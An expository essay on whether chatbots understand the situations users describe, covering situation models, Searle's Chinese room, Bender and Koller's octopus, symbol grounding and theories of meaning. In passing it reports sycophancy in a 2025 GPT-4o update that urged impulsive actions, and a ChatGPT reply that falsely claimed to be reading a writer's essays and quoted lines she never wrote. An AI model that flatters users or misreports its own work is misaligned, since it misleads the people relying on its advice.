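# Do chatbots understand the situations people describe to them, and can their advice be trusted if they do not?

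## What it would mean to understand a described situation

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. People use them to write code, look things up, and ask what to do about a marriage, a rash or a job. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier. Some researchers and philosophers hold that a chatbot has no grasp of a person's circumstances and no purpose regarding that person. Others hold that a network trained on enough text comes to represent what the words are about.

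Suppose someone types this:

> My manager moved my desk away from the team the week after I reported his expenses. My husband says I'm imagining things. Should I resign on Friday?

The message states only that the writer reported the manager's expenses, that the manager moved the desk the following week, that the husband disagrees about something, and that the writer is thinking of resigning on Friday. It never states that the move was a punishment, but nearly every reader will take that to be the point, because people know what managers sometimes do to those who report them. The husband's remark makes sense only as a response to this unstated accusation, since the desk plainly moved and the motive is the only thing the writer could be imagining.

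The writer of the message doesn't mention their savings, their contract or notice period, or which country's employment law would apply. They also don't say whether anyone else moved or whether the manager knows who reported him. That last omission matters a good deal, because a manager who doesn't know who made the report can't be punishing the writer for it.

The described situation is what the writer states and implies, while the actual situation includes whatever the writer left out or got wrong. The company may have settled the new seating plan months ago, or the manager may have read the complaint on the morning he moved the desk. The same three sentences fit either case, so a reader could understand the description perfectly and still be wrong about the facts. No reader, human or machine, can tell from this message how much the writer has saved. A reader can notice that this information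 is missing and ask for it, but only with some idea of what a decision to resign depends on.

Readers routinely infer retaliation almost without noticing. The psychologist Johnson-Laird (1985), in *Logical Thinking*, gave the example of a newspaper report that mentions a fault in a signalling circuit and then a crash that led to the deaths of ten passengers. Readers conclude at once that the passengers died in the crash, but the report could go on to reveal that they survived it and that their captors shot them as spies. Johnson-Laird calls this an implicit inference, which is fast, effortless, usually outside awareness and, by the standards of logic, invalid. Readers hold the conclusion by default until later evidence overrules it. The inference of retaliation in the desk message works the same way. An adviser who understands the message will draw that inference while recognizing that the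 evidence does not establish it.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

The program first cuts the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that places it as a point in a space of many dimensions (Schüle, 2024, *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*). The layers of the network transform these vectors, and a mechanism called attention compares the tokens with one another, so that a word's vector comes to depend on its neighbours. In Schüle's example, "play" has one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". Finally, the network gives a probability for every token that might come next.

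A language model in this sense assigns a probability to a whole sequence of tokens x₁ to x_T by multiplying one conditional probability per token:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1)

To write a reply, the program samples one token from the distribution for the next position, adds it to the text and runs the network again. After "Should I resign on Friday?" the first token might be "Before". Once "Before" is added, "you" becomes a likely next token, and the program repeats these steps until the reply is complete.

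In the first stage of training, the network predicts each next token of a text, and developers adjust it to give the right token more probability. They repeat this over an enormous body of writing. A network with only this training continues texts, so it might follow the desk message with a fourth sentence of complaint as readily as with advice.

A second stage of training makes the model an adviser. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it first fine-tuned its models on ideal responses from people or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals covered correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers.

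User ratings can cause trouble as a training signal. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with people or flatter them regardless of merit. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Such a model might have encouraged someone who was half-minded to resign on Friday to go ahead. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release. The company thought that several changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had likely made things worse.

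None of this settles whether a chatbot understands anything. Developers train the network to predict the next token, and it could learn to do that in more than one way. Word statistics might be enough for the desk message, since advice columns and forums contain many similar letters. Or the network might predict better if it keeps track of who did what to whom, and in what order. Schüle thinks the human-feedback stage mostly controls the output and leaves the model's semantic capabilities unchanged, though he notes that other philosophers disagree. If he is right, any representation a chatbot has of the office comes mainly from learning to predict tokens, while its habits of encouragement or caution come mainly from human feedback.

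### What human readers build

Psychologists had a similar argument about people. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) reports that until the early 1980s, most cognitive psychologists took comprehension to mean building and retrieving a mental representation of the text itself. Two books published in 1983 changed this, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and the other by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. Both proposed that readers also represent the situation the text describes. Johnson-Laird called this representation a mental model, and van Dijk and Kintsch called it a situation model. It covers the people, objects, events, causes and aims a text is about, as distinct from its wording.

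A 1972 experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks, which Zwaan and Radvansky retell, shows the difference. Some participants heard "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." Later, they often mistook a version ending in "beneath it" for the sentence they had heard. Other participants heard that the turtles rested beside the log, and they rarely made the same mistake when "them" was changed to "it". The swap fits the first scene, because a fish that swims under turtles on a log also swims under the log. It changes the second scene, where the fish swims under the turtles but not the log. Participants had remembered the scene but not the exact words.

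The desk message can be changed in the same way. Replacing "the week after" with "the week before" changes only one word, but the charge of retaliation no longer holds. If anything, the report now looks like the writer's response to the move. Rewording the whole message, with "boss" for "manager" and "quit" for "resign", changes almost every word but leaves the situation the same. A reader with a situation model should respond differently after the first change but not after the second.

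Johnson-Laird had in mind a model rich enough to represent a football game, with a sequence of events in time and space, causal relations, and players with intentions who act under rules. Zwaan and Radvansky complained that nearly all the experiments since had tested one dimension at a time, usually space or cause. The turtle example likewise involves only spatial layout. To see possible retaliation in the desk message, a reader has to combine time, cause and motive.

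They also distinguish situation models from schemata, which represent stereotyped situations. A restaurant schema covers menus, waiters and bills in general, while a situation model represents one particular lunch at one particular restaurant. Readers use schemata as building blocks for situation models. Advice such as "Keep a written record, check the company's policy on complaints, and don't resign in anger" fits the schema of retaliation at work and would suit thousands of letters. The advice is decent, but it is weak evidence that the adviser has a model of the particular desk, husband and Friday in this letter.

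Background knowledge helps people build the specific model. In a study of children who read about a football match, third-graders who knew the game recalled 54 per cent of the ideas in the text, against 42 per cent for seventh-graders who did not. For the same reason, an employment lawyer would presumably understand the desk message better than a teenager would.

Readers represent the conversation as well as its subject. In *Discourse-Cognition-Society*, van Dijk (2014) calls the representation of the conversation a context model. It covers who is talking to whom, with what aims, and what each already knows. In the desk case, it would include the possibility that the writer has already decided and wants permission. The closest equivalent in a language model would be a user model, meaning whatever it represents about the person writing to it. Van Dijk also points out that a speaker's model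 of an event is much fuller than the text, and that recipients fill in the rest from their own memories, so the two can end up with different models of the same event. This happens even between friends, and doesn't mean there is anything wrong with the listener.

He also holds that situation models are embodied and include sights, feelings and personal opinions. Taken strictly, that definition would rule out a situation model in any system trained only on text. The weaker notion of an internal representation leaves the question open to investigation. An internal representation is a pattern of activity inside a language model that carries information about something and that the model uses. Researchers look for such patterns with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a given fact from the activity.

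### Two sceptical claims

People who doubt chatbots often make two separate claims as if they were one. The first is that the model does not represent the situation a person describes. The second is that it does not choose to steer the person, where steering means moving someone, intentionally or not, towards a belief or a decision.

A court interpreter can follow a witness's whole story without wanting the witness to do anything. A language model might similarly represent the desk, the manager and the report in detail but have no aim that concerns the writer. The first sceptical claim would then be false and the second true. A salesman who has not listened to his customer is the reverse case, since he knows what he wants the customer to do and gives everyone the same pitch. A program that picked whichever stock reply was most likely to bring a person back tomorrow would come close to this,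 because it would select for an effect on the writer without any representation of the office. Whether such selection counts as choosing is debatable. Still, proof that a model understands situations well or badly would not show whether it has aims concerning anyone.

A chatbot can steer people without representing their situation or choosing to steer them. OpenAI did not intend its April 2025 update to urge impulsive actions, and we need not suppose that the model intended it either, since training had made such replies more likely. So even if the sceptic is right on both counts, a reply could still push the writer into resigning. The two claims do point to different dangers. A model with no representation of the situation may give advice that matches the wording of the description but not the situation itself. If the model does choose to steer, the danger is that its advice fits the situation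 very well but serves some other purpose.

### Does system S understand target T?

The word "understand" has been vague so far, and that causes some of the disagreement. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues proposed that every claim on the subject should answer a question of the form "Does S understand T?" that specifies the system S and the target T. The group, which comes from philosophy, psychology and computer science, offers a set of distinctions without endorsing any one account of understanding.

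Whether S understands T depends on what each letter stands for. S might be a trained model on its own, or that model with a search tool that can fetch employment law. It might also be the chatbot and the writer together, who have more information about the actual situation between them once the chatbot has asked "Does he know it was you?" and the writer has answered. T might be English, the described situation, the writer as a person, or what really happened at the office, and understanding one of these does not imply understanding another.

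The remaining word to define is "understand". Chen and colleagues use two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observed distances and returns the entry for that time. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The result is 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 after two. The formula leaves out air resistance, so it can be less accurate than the table at the times the table covers. On the same test, LOOK-UP is right 83 per cent of the time and EQUATION 76 per cent.

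Two scientists, called Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, disagree about whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because it scored higher, while Dr Decode picks EQUATION because its inner structure captures something about how the distances come about. They accept all the same facts but differ on whether a score constitutes understanding or is only evidence for it, and no further score on the same test could settle that.

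Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding means having the right internal structure. EQUATION, unlike LOOK-UP, explicitly represents how distance depends on time. Much of the talk about world models fits this account, since a world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and affects behaviour. The psychology of reading also fits, insofar as it equates comprehension with a coherent situation model.

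On Dr Benchmark's ability-based account, understanding is being able to perform across cases. This account need not favour LOOK-UP, because it can require performance on new cases. EQUATION puts the fall after two and a half seconds at 30.6 metres, but LOOK-UP has no answer if the table has no entry for that time. Suppose the testers double the test by adding questions about times absent from the table. LOOK-UP gets none of the new ones right and drops to 41.5 per cent overall. EQUATION stays at 76 if its accuracy holds up, so the original ranking depended on which questions the testers included.

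The reversal does not prove understanding either, since someone could answer it with a longer look-up table. The philosopher Ned Block drew on this possibility when he imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by using such tables. John Searle's Chinese room is a similar thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions.

A chatbot that in effect retrieved the usual answer to each problem could do very well on a benchmark of common workplace problems, but still give the same advice to an employee whose desk was moved the week before they made a report as to one whose desk was moved afterward. A chatbot that had worked out how retaliation depends on what the manager knew might do worse on routine cases, because it knew less local detail, but better on unusual ones, which come up fairly often when people ask for advice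 about their lives.

Exam results raise the same problem. Chen and colleagues cite GPT-4's score in the top ten per cent on the American bar exam. A law student who scores that well usually also has experience and can handle new cases. Examiners rely on that connection, but nobody can assume that it holds for a machine.

Both accounts have problems. A model-based account has to specify which internal properties count as understanding, and those properties have to affect what the system does. We hesitate to credit a person with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if they constantly misapply it, whatever a brain scan might show. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, add that a system can track every state and cause and still miss what matters. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of falling dominoes, which tests whether a number is prime. When the input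 is 641, one particular domino never falls. A model that tracks each domino can report that its neighbours never fell either, but the explanation is that 641 is prime. One could add "641 is prime" to the model as a further state, but Gupta and Pruthi reply that the notion of a world model then stretches to cover anything and explains less. They do not claim that machines cannot understand. Similarly, a system might represent every person and event in the desk message correctly and still fail to register that the writer is asking whether to trust their own judgement over their husband's.

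The difficulty for ability-based accounts is deciding how far to generalise from good answers. Good answers about objects in a vacuum may show an understanding of falling objects, or only of falling objects in a vacuum, and systems that score highest on familiar benchmarks often do poorly when the data shift slightly. A natural response is to require both structure and performance. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) requires both, along with a stable connection between the internal model and its target. He argues that present deep learning systems often meet this standard, though they generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. In the desk case, the connection to the target is the problematic requirement, because the chatbot's only link to the actual office is what the writer types.

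Chen and colleagues treat such links as a possible extra requirement about origin, that the model or ability must have come about through the right kind of contact with the target. Their example is an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Another person, Alex B., is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same state, but it has never met her. If we say that it understands Alex and not Alex B., the reason must lie in its history. Similarly, two strangers in different cities might send the desk message, word for word, on the same Monday. Under the origin requirement, each reply is about the sender's own office. But the link gives the chatbot no extra information. If it has only the message, it has no basis for advising the sender whose manager is vindictive any differently from the one whose floor is getting new carpets.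 Philosophers use the term grounding for a connection between words and the things they are about, through perception, action or a chain of use, and they dispute whether training on text provides it.

The other possible requirement is experience. On this view, understanding a grieving person requires some sense of what grief is like, and understanding the desk writer may require knowing what it is like to be frozen out at work. There is no accepted way to measure experience in a machine. Chen and colleagues also suggest that experience may matter as a cause of understanding, since perhaps only those who have loved can form an adequate model of love, even though the understanding consists in having the model.

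Which account to use depends partly on what the system is for. The paper suggests that performance may matter most if an AI system is a tool, but that people may also care about origin and experience if it is a therapist, teacher or companion. Someone who asks about resigning could want to rely on the system or to trust it. Relying on a source means acting as if it will be right, which is all they need to learn the notice period. Trust adds the expectation that the source is answerable or cares, and they may want that when they ask it to weigh their judgement against their husband's.

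## Arguments that text alone cannot give understanding, and the replies

John Searle's Chinese room is the best known of several arguments that a chatbot cannot understand what people write to it. People often treat these arguments as one, but their premises differ. Some would show only that a chatbot's words lack something that human words have, while others give people reason to expect bad advice.

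### The Chinese room

Searle published the argument in 1980 against programs that answered questions about short stories. In his example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or tipping. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, readers answer that he didn't, even though the story doesn't include this detail. A program with stored information about restaurants could give the same answer, and some researchers concluded from this that the program understood the story.

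Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in stories and questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. The rules tell him which characters to pass back, based only on the shapes of the characters he receives, and the people outside read what he passes back as answers. If the rules are good enough, the answers are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle does not know what the stories, questions or answers mean.

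1. A person who follows the rule book does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. That person does not come to understand Chinese.
3. If the person does not understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

For a chatbot, the book would hold billions of numbers, and the person might need many lifetimes to do the arithmetic for one word of a reply. This makes the scene harder to picture but doesn't change the steps.

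The systems reply denies step 3. The person in the room does the job of a processor, and the understanding may belong to the whole system of person, book and paper, much as a brain can understand English though none of its cells does. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, do the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. His critics reply that someone can run a program in his head without access to what it represents. Asked in English, the man has no idea what the story is about, yet the Chinese answers he produces correctly explain why the customer left. If we have to specify which system understands, the man and the program he runs may be two different systems. Searle found that absurd. The thought experiment can't settle step 3, because his case rests on what the man would report about himself, and his critics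 think that evidence is irrelevant.

Supporters of the robot reply make a larger concession, that a program confined to text understands nothing, but they argue that it could understand if it were put in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied that the man in the room would receive the camera's signals as more characters, and that some of the characters he passed out would move the arms without his knowing it. Searle again assumes that the man is the right place to look for understanding.

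Searle assumes the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument gives no reason to expect a wrong answer about the hamburger. Someone who wants only correct advice could accept all four steps of it and keep using the chatbot.

### The octopus and the bear

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language would give wrong answers on a sufficiently sensitive test. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks, sounds or bytes. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. They define understanding as recovering i from e.

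Listeners do this in two stages, using a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s. "Should I resign on Friday?" has the same conventional meaning whoever asks it. To work out whether the speaker wants advice or permission, a listener must also use what they know about the speaker and the situation. Bender and Koller claim that form alone carries too little information for a learner to recover either relation.

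In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

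O handles small talk well because A and B have mostly exchanged trivial notes about their days. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and could not build the catapult, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she reads meaning into the reply.

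Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller argue that answering her takes creative thinking and an accurate mapping from words to things, and that O has no such mapping. They write that O would fail here if A lived long enough to notice the deception. In December 2019, they typed a similar plea into a demonstration of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and it returned "You're not going to get away with this!"

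1. To understand an utterance is to recover what its speaker wants to convey, which concerns something outside language.
2. A system trained on text alone observes only forms.
3. Forms alone do not carry enough information to recover what speakers want to convey.
4. So such a system does not understand, and in a new enough situation its replies will fail.

The prediction about the bear has not held up. Current chatbots usually answer A's plea with advice a park ranger might give, such as not to run, to back away, to look as large as possible, and to keep the sticks between oneself and the animal. This may be an easy test, since the web has many leaflets about bears, but chatbots also give usable answers to requests that no leaflet covers. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) recounts how the journalist Ezra Klein gave GPT-5 his children's details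 and asked for a camp on two days when the usual ones were closed. He got almost a dozen options, all real, and enrolled a child in one.

*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) had questioned the scene earlier, asking whether it was so unrealistic that O could say something reasonably creative about sticks and bears. On that view, text is enough for understanding in the sense of structural knowledge, but not in the sense of being able to act in the world, which also takes motor skills. A's request calls for the first kind, since she is the one holding the sticks. O could know from other messages that bears are heavy and fast, that sticks can be lashed together, and that A had rope when she built the catapult. B, on another island, can't see the bear either, so both advisers have only A's description of what is happening. If B gives better advice, it is because B knows more about bears and sticks.

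A defender of the octopus argument could respond to the chatbots' success in at least three ways. One is to say that the chatbots have memorised the leaflets. Bender and Koller argued that people always have new things to convey, so O would need infinitely many stored pairs of message and reply. That rules out a look-up table, but a learner might find something more compact, like EQUATION for falling objects. Step 3 is the claim that text does not allow this, and the argument offers little support for it beyond the thought experiments.

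A second response is that current chatbots have learned from more than the form of language. Bender and Koller's argument exempts systems whose training includes photographs, labelled relations between sentences, or records of whether a conversation succeeded. User ratings resemble such records, and many chatbots now also train on images. With these exemptions, the principle can still hold, but it has little bearing on the chatbots people consult.

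The third response is to deny that good answers need understanding. Bender and Koller come close to this when they discuss translation programs trained on separate texts in two languages. They write that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on paired translations, a surprising consequence might be that accurate translation needs no understanding. One could say the same about advice on bears, but that would mean giving up the prediction in step 4. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) restates that prediction as the claim that more complicated queries would necessarily expose the octopus. Someone can always pose a harder query, so the prediction needs some limit on difficulty before success can count against it.

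Good answers do not prove understanding. In the bear scene of the octopus test, A is running from a bear and the octopus, O, has to answer her call for help. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) interprets the scene as requiring O to understand A's situation accurately in order to give a convincing answer, but objects that the test shares severe drawbacks with the Turing test. One of them is surely that the judge is a woman running from a bear, who is in no position to assess whether a reply is good advice or only sounds like it.

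Bender made a related claim with Gebru and colleagues in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the source of chatbots' best-known nickname. The paper described a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine (hence "stochastic") and without reference to meaning. The paper argues that readers fail to notice this because people tend to interpret text as conveying coherent meaning and intent, whatever produced it. On this view, if one side of a conversation has no meaning, the other side's comprehension is "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language".

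The point about readers is sound, and it would hold even if the models understood much of what they process. The description of the model is harder to defend. Developers train a network to predict the next token, and the philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), thinks it plausible that systems with world models will in the long run predict text better than systems without them. He mentions a network trained on moves in the board game Othello that seems to keep track of the board. A network could be stochastic in its output and still represent what the text is about, and whether it does has to be investigated.

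### Whether a chatbot's words mean anything

Bender and Koller tie meaning to communicative intent, an idea they take from the philosopher Paul Grice. In 1957 he argued that to mean something by an utterance is to intend an effect on a hearer, and to intend that the hearer's recognition of this intention help bring it about. A colleague who coughs because she has a cold means nothing by it. But if she coughs because the manager is at the door, she wants her friends to stop talking, and to do so because they see that she wants them to.

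Stone and Stojnić turn the resulting problem for chatbots into three claims that cannot all be true:

1. What chatbots output is meaningful.
2. An utterance is meaningful only if whatever produced it had communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

A sceptic accepts the second and third claims and rejects the first. A strong tradition supports the second. In "He noticed a weird racket in the closet", "racket" could be the word for a noise or the word for sports equipment. The philosopher David Kaplan holds that a speaker's intention determines which of the two words the speaker has used. Many philosophers also think intention determines what "that" and "there" refer to.

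Stone and Stojnić support the third claim by pointing to how chatbots are trained. Training rewards particular texts in particular contexts, and nothing guarantees that it consistently favours texts that convey one proposition over texts that convey another. It might favour certain words, whatever they convey. For example, if a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds "I think it's P", a sycophantic model might answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, so that the user gets a "Yes" either way. The rewards also reflect what hired raters liked on average, whereas a Gricean intention concerns a particular hearer's state of mind. Whether a system could aim to influence someone in a weaker sense is a separate question.

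Philosophers who are more impressed by chatbots reject the third claim. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, for example, treat ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić instead reject the second claim, arguing that it is false even of people. Suppose a doctor means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. Or suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. Her answer is false and she loses the point, which would be hard to explain if words had meaning only through the speaker's intention.

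On this account, the process that selects a word determines which word it is. When people speak, they activate an item in their mental lexicon, and that item counts as a certain word because a causal chain connects it, through other speakers, to the word's first use. Training a language model pushes the vectors for "racket" one way when it appears near "tennis" and "serve", and another way when it appears near "din" and "banging". Eventually the network in effect selects between two words, and because both trace back to human speakers, they carry their ordinary meaning. A chess program similarly makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

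A Gricean could object that the doctor and the contestant are people with intentions, and that their slips get their meaning from ordinary, successful speech. That seems right, but it isn't enough to defend the second claim. If an utterance can get its meaning from a community's practice even when the speaker has the wrong intention, the sceptic has to explain why an utterance with no intention behind it cannot. The further argument that linguistic rules also settle what pronouns refer to depends on a more contested theory of grammar.

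The practical case for the first claim, that chatbots' sentences have meaning, is that people need it to criticise chatbots. Only a meaningful sentence can be false. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked if it was really reading them, the reply began "I am actually reading them—every word" and quoted lines she had never written. The program had not retrieved the essays, so the reply was false.

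Stone and Stojnić call this a low bar. A crude program that stitched together retrieved passages would meet it too. So "He may be punishing you for the report" is a real claim about the manager, whether or not the chatbot represents the office. The claim can be wrong, and it can lead the user to resign.

### How words connect to things

Bender and Koller also rely on what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. His example is a person who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never connects any of them to a real horse or cup of tea.

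1. A symbol is about something only if it connects with that thing, and not just with other symbols.
2. Text supplies only connections between symbols.
3. So the symbols of a system trained on text are about nothing.

One reply rejects the second premise. Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he got it from a community where some people can tell them apart. Saul Kripke similarly argued that a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that begins with the person named. Models train on text by people who got their words through such chains. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argue along these lines that a model's words may also refer to things.

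It is difficult to say what it takes to join a chain. Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from, which brings back the dispute about intention. According to Stone and Stojnić, Mandelkern and Linzen avoid this problem by regarding ChatGPT as a member of our linguistic community. Stone and Stojnić themselves think that the right history and the right mechanism of selection are enough to join a chain.

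Even if the reply succeeds, it offers less than an advice-seeker might hope. Putnam could refer to elms and would still have been no help in deciding which tree to cut down. When ChatGPT told Guinzburg that her piece was "stunning", the comment was about her essay, as Stone and Stojnić insist, but it was worthless as a judgement because the program had never processed a line of the essay.

Another reply rejects the first premise. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) traces that premise to representationalism, the view that language serves to mirror the facts of the world. The alternative is that a word or concept gets its meaning largely from its role in thought, which consists of what leads to it and what follows from it. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that models probably capture important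 parts of meaning in this way. "Resign" suits the theory well. To know what it means is to know that someone who resigns gives up the job, may owe notice, and may lose a claim that a dismissed employee would have. A resignation, unlike a coconut, is not an object one can point at, and text records most of what follows from one.

The role account of meaning fits words for smells and textures less well. An old objection also holds that role does not determine reference, since two words could play matching roles in two communities and still refer to different things. Inherited reference could fill that gap, so the two replies are stronger together than alone. Piantadosi and Hill also argue that if meaning lies in how internal states relate to one another, researchers have to examine those states, because they cannot determine meaning from a model's training data or objective.

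*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers evidence on how much of the world text reflects. It compares embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words or pictures. It reports that the embeddings a language model forms from text alone can align closely with those a vision model forms from images alone after a simple linear transformation, roughly as two maps of the same city match once someone rotates and rescales one of them. The paper concludes that statistical patterns in text can carry implicit grounding.

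Bender and Koller had imagined a similar case, a system trained on English text and unlabelled photographs with no link between them. They called it ridiculous to expect that system to answer questions about a picture, since nothing in its training connects words with images. The alignment makes the expectation less ridiculous, because most of the connection may already be in the shared structure. But researchers ordinarily fit such a transformation with known pairs of words and pictures, and the octopus would need at least a few.

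Even a complete answer to the grounding problem would not settle whether a model represents how the world works, a question that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates from basic semantic competence. A system could use "manager", "desk" and "report" with their proper meanings and still lose track of whether the report came before the move.

### A representation without a practice

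Most of the replies so far involve looking inside the model to see what it represents. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that this is the wrong place to look. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared speaking to making moves in a game. Wittgenstein imagined someone who keeps a diary of a private sensation and writes "S" each time it returns. Nobody else could check an entry, so nothing distinguishes a correct "S" from one that only seems correct to the writer. Wittgenstein concluded that "S" has no meaning.

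Fenoglio adds Robert Brandom's account of what the players do. Asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge, and the players keep score of what each has committed to and whether they are entitled to it. Someone who tells a friend "He can't sack you for that" can expect her to challenge the claim if her boss does sack her.

1. Words have meaning through a practice in which participants commit themselves, ask for reasons and hold one another to account.
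2. What an internal state represents depends on its role in such a practice, and not the other way round.
3. A language model takes on no commitments and answers to nobody. The people who use it judge whether its output is correct, bear the responsibility and decide what the output counts for.
4. So a better world model brings a system no closer to understanding.

Fenoglio calls a world model "a representation without a practice". He applies this description equally to language models and to the systems that some researchers propose as their successors, which would learn by predicting what they observe. Such a system keeps only the details relevant to its task. Fenoglio objects that an engineer has set the task, so the system does not decide which details ought to matter and never has to justify the choice.

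The argument depends mostly on its second premise, and animals are an awkward case for that premise. A rat that has learned a maze can take a new route when someone blocks the old one. The usual explanation is that the rat has an internal map of the maze, yet rats do not ask one another for reasons. A follower of Brandom can answer that the rat responds reliably to its surroundings without having concepts. This is consistent, but it reserves words like "concept" and "meaning" for creatures that argue with each other. Even without concepts in this sense, the rat finds the food, and a model that tracked the order of events at the office in the same way could give better advice than one that didn't.

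Fenoglio accepts that no test could count against his argument. He argues that taking part in the practice depends on having a standing in it, and that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". In his view, more capable models produce more persuasive output but still do not take part, though he leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a standing. Because his argument applies at every level of ability, it cannot be used to predict how often a chatbot will be wrong. He describes fabricated facts as a mismatch between what readers expect and what the system was built to do. But two chatbots with the same readers can fabricate at different rates because of differences between the chatbots themselves.

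His third premise is much harder to dispute. If the desk writer resigns on a chatbot's advice and loses her claim, any apology from the chatbot will involve no sacrifice, and it will not be more careful next time because of her. That is a serious lack for someone deciding whether to trust a source, as opposed to relying on it.

Wittgenstein's ideas do not necessarily lead to Fenoglio's conclusion. *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026) starts from the same notion of meaning as use and contends that language models do language without understanding it. But it argues that the models ground their symbols in practices because they have absorbed a "cultural intelligence" from the way people use words. The two papers agree that the models lack understanding but disagree about how far a record of a practice can connect a system to that practice.

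### Having felt something

The last argument concerns people who write in distress, and it seldom appears in so bare a form:

1. To understand a person in distress, one has to know what the distress is like.
2. Only someone who has felt something similar knows what it is like.
3. A chatbot has felt nothing.
4. So a chatbot cannot understand a person in distress.

Nobody can yet test the third premise, but most people would accept it, as Fenoglio does. He says that emotional words in a message activate associations the model learned from human writing, and that this is enough to make the reply feel caring.

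The first premise conflates knowing what someone feels with sharing the feeling. An accurate adviser can tell what someone feels, what set it off and what is likely to make it worse. In the desk writer's case, that might mean seeing that her husband's remark hurt more than the move did, because it left her alone with the suspicion. Sharing the feeling would mean being hurt or frightened along with her. People often do one without the other. A confidence trickster may read a widow's grief precisely and feel none of it, while a devoted friend can weep with her but be mistaken about what is upsetting her.

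If understanding means accuracy, the first premise is doubtful. A midwife who has never given birth may know better than most mothers what a woman in labour will feel in the next hour, because she has watched and listened to hundreds of others. Language models train on the many accounts people have written of what grief, shame and panic did to them, though the models may learn poorly from these accounts. People who have been through a loss may also notice things that nobody writes down, which is one way to read Chen and colleagues' suggestion that experience could be a cause of understanding. How accurate chatbots are about feelings is therefore something to test.

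If understanding someone means sharing their feelings, the first premise is true by definition, and a chatbot without feelings does not understand, however good its predictions are. On Stone and Stojnić's account, a chatbot's "I know exactly how you feel" has its ordinary meaning, so under this definition it would be false.

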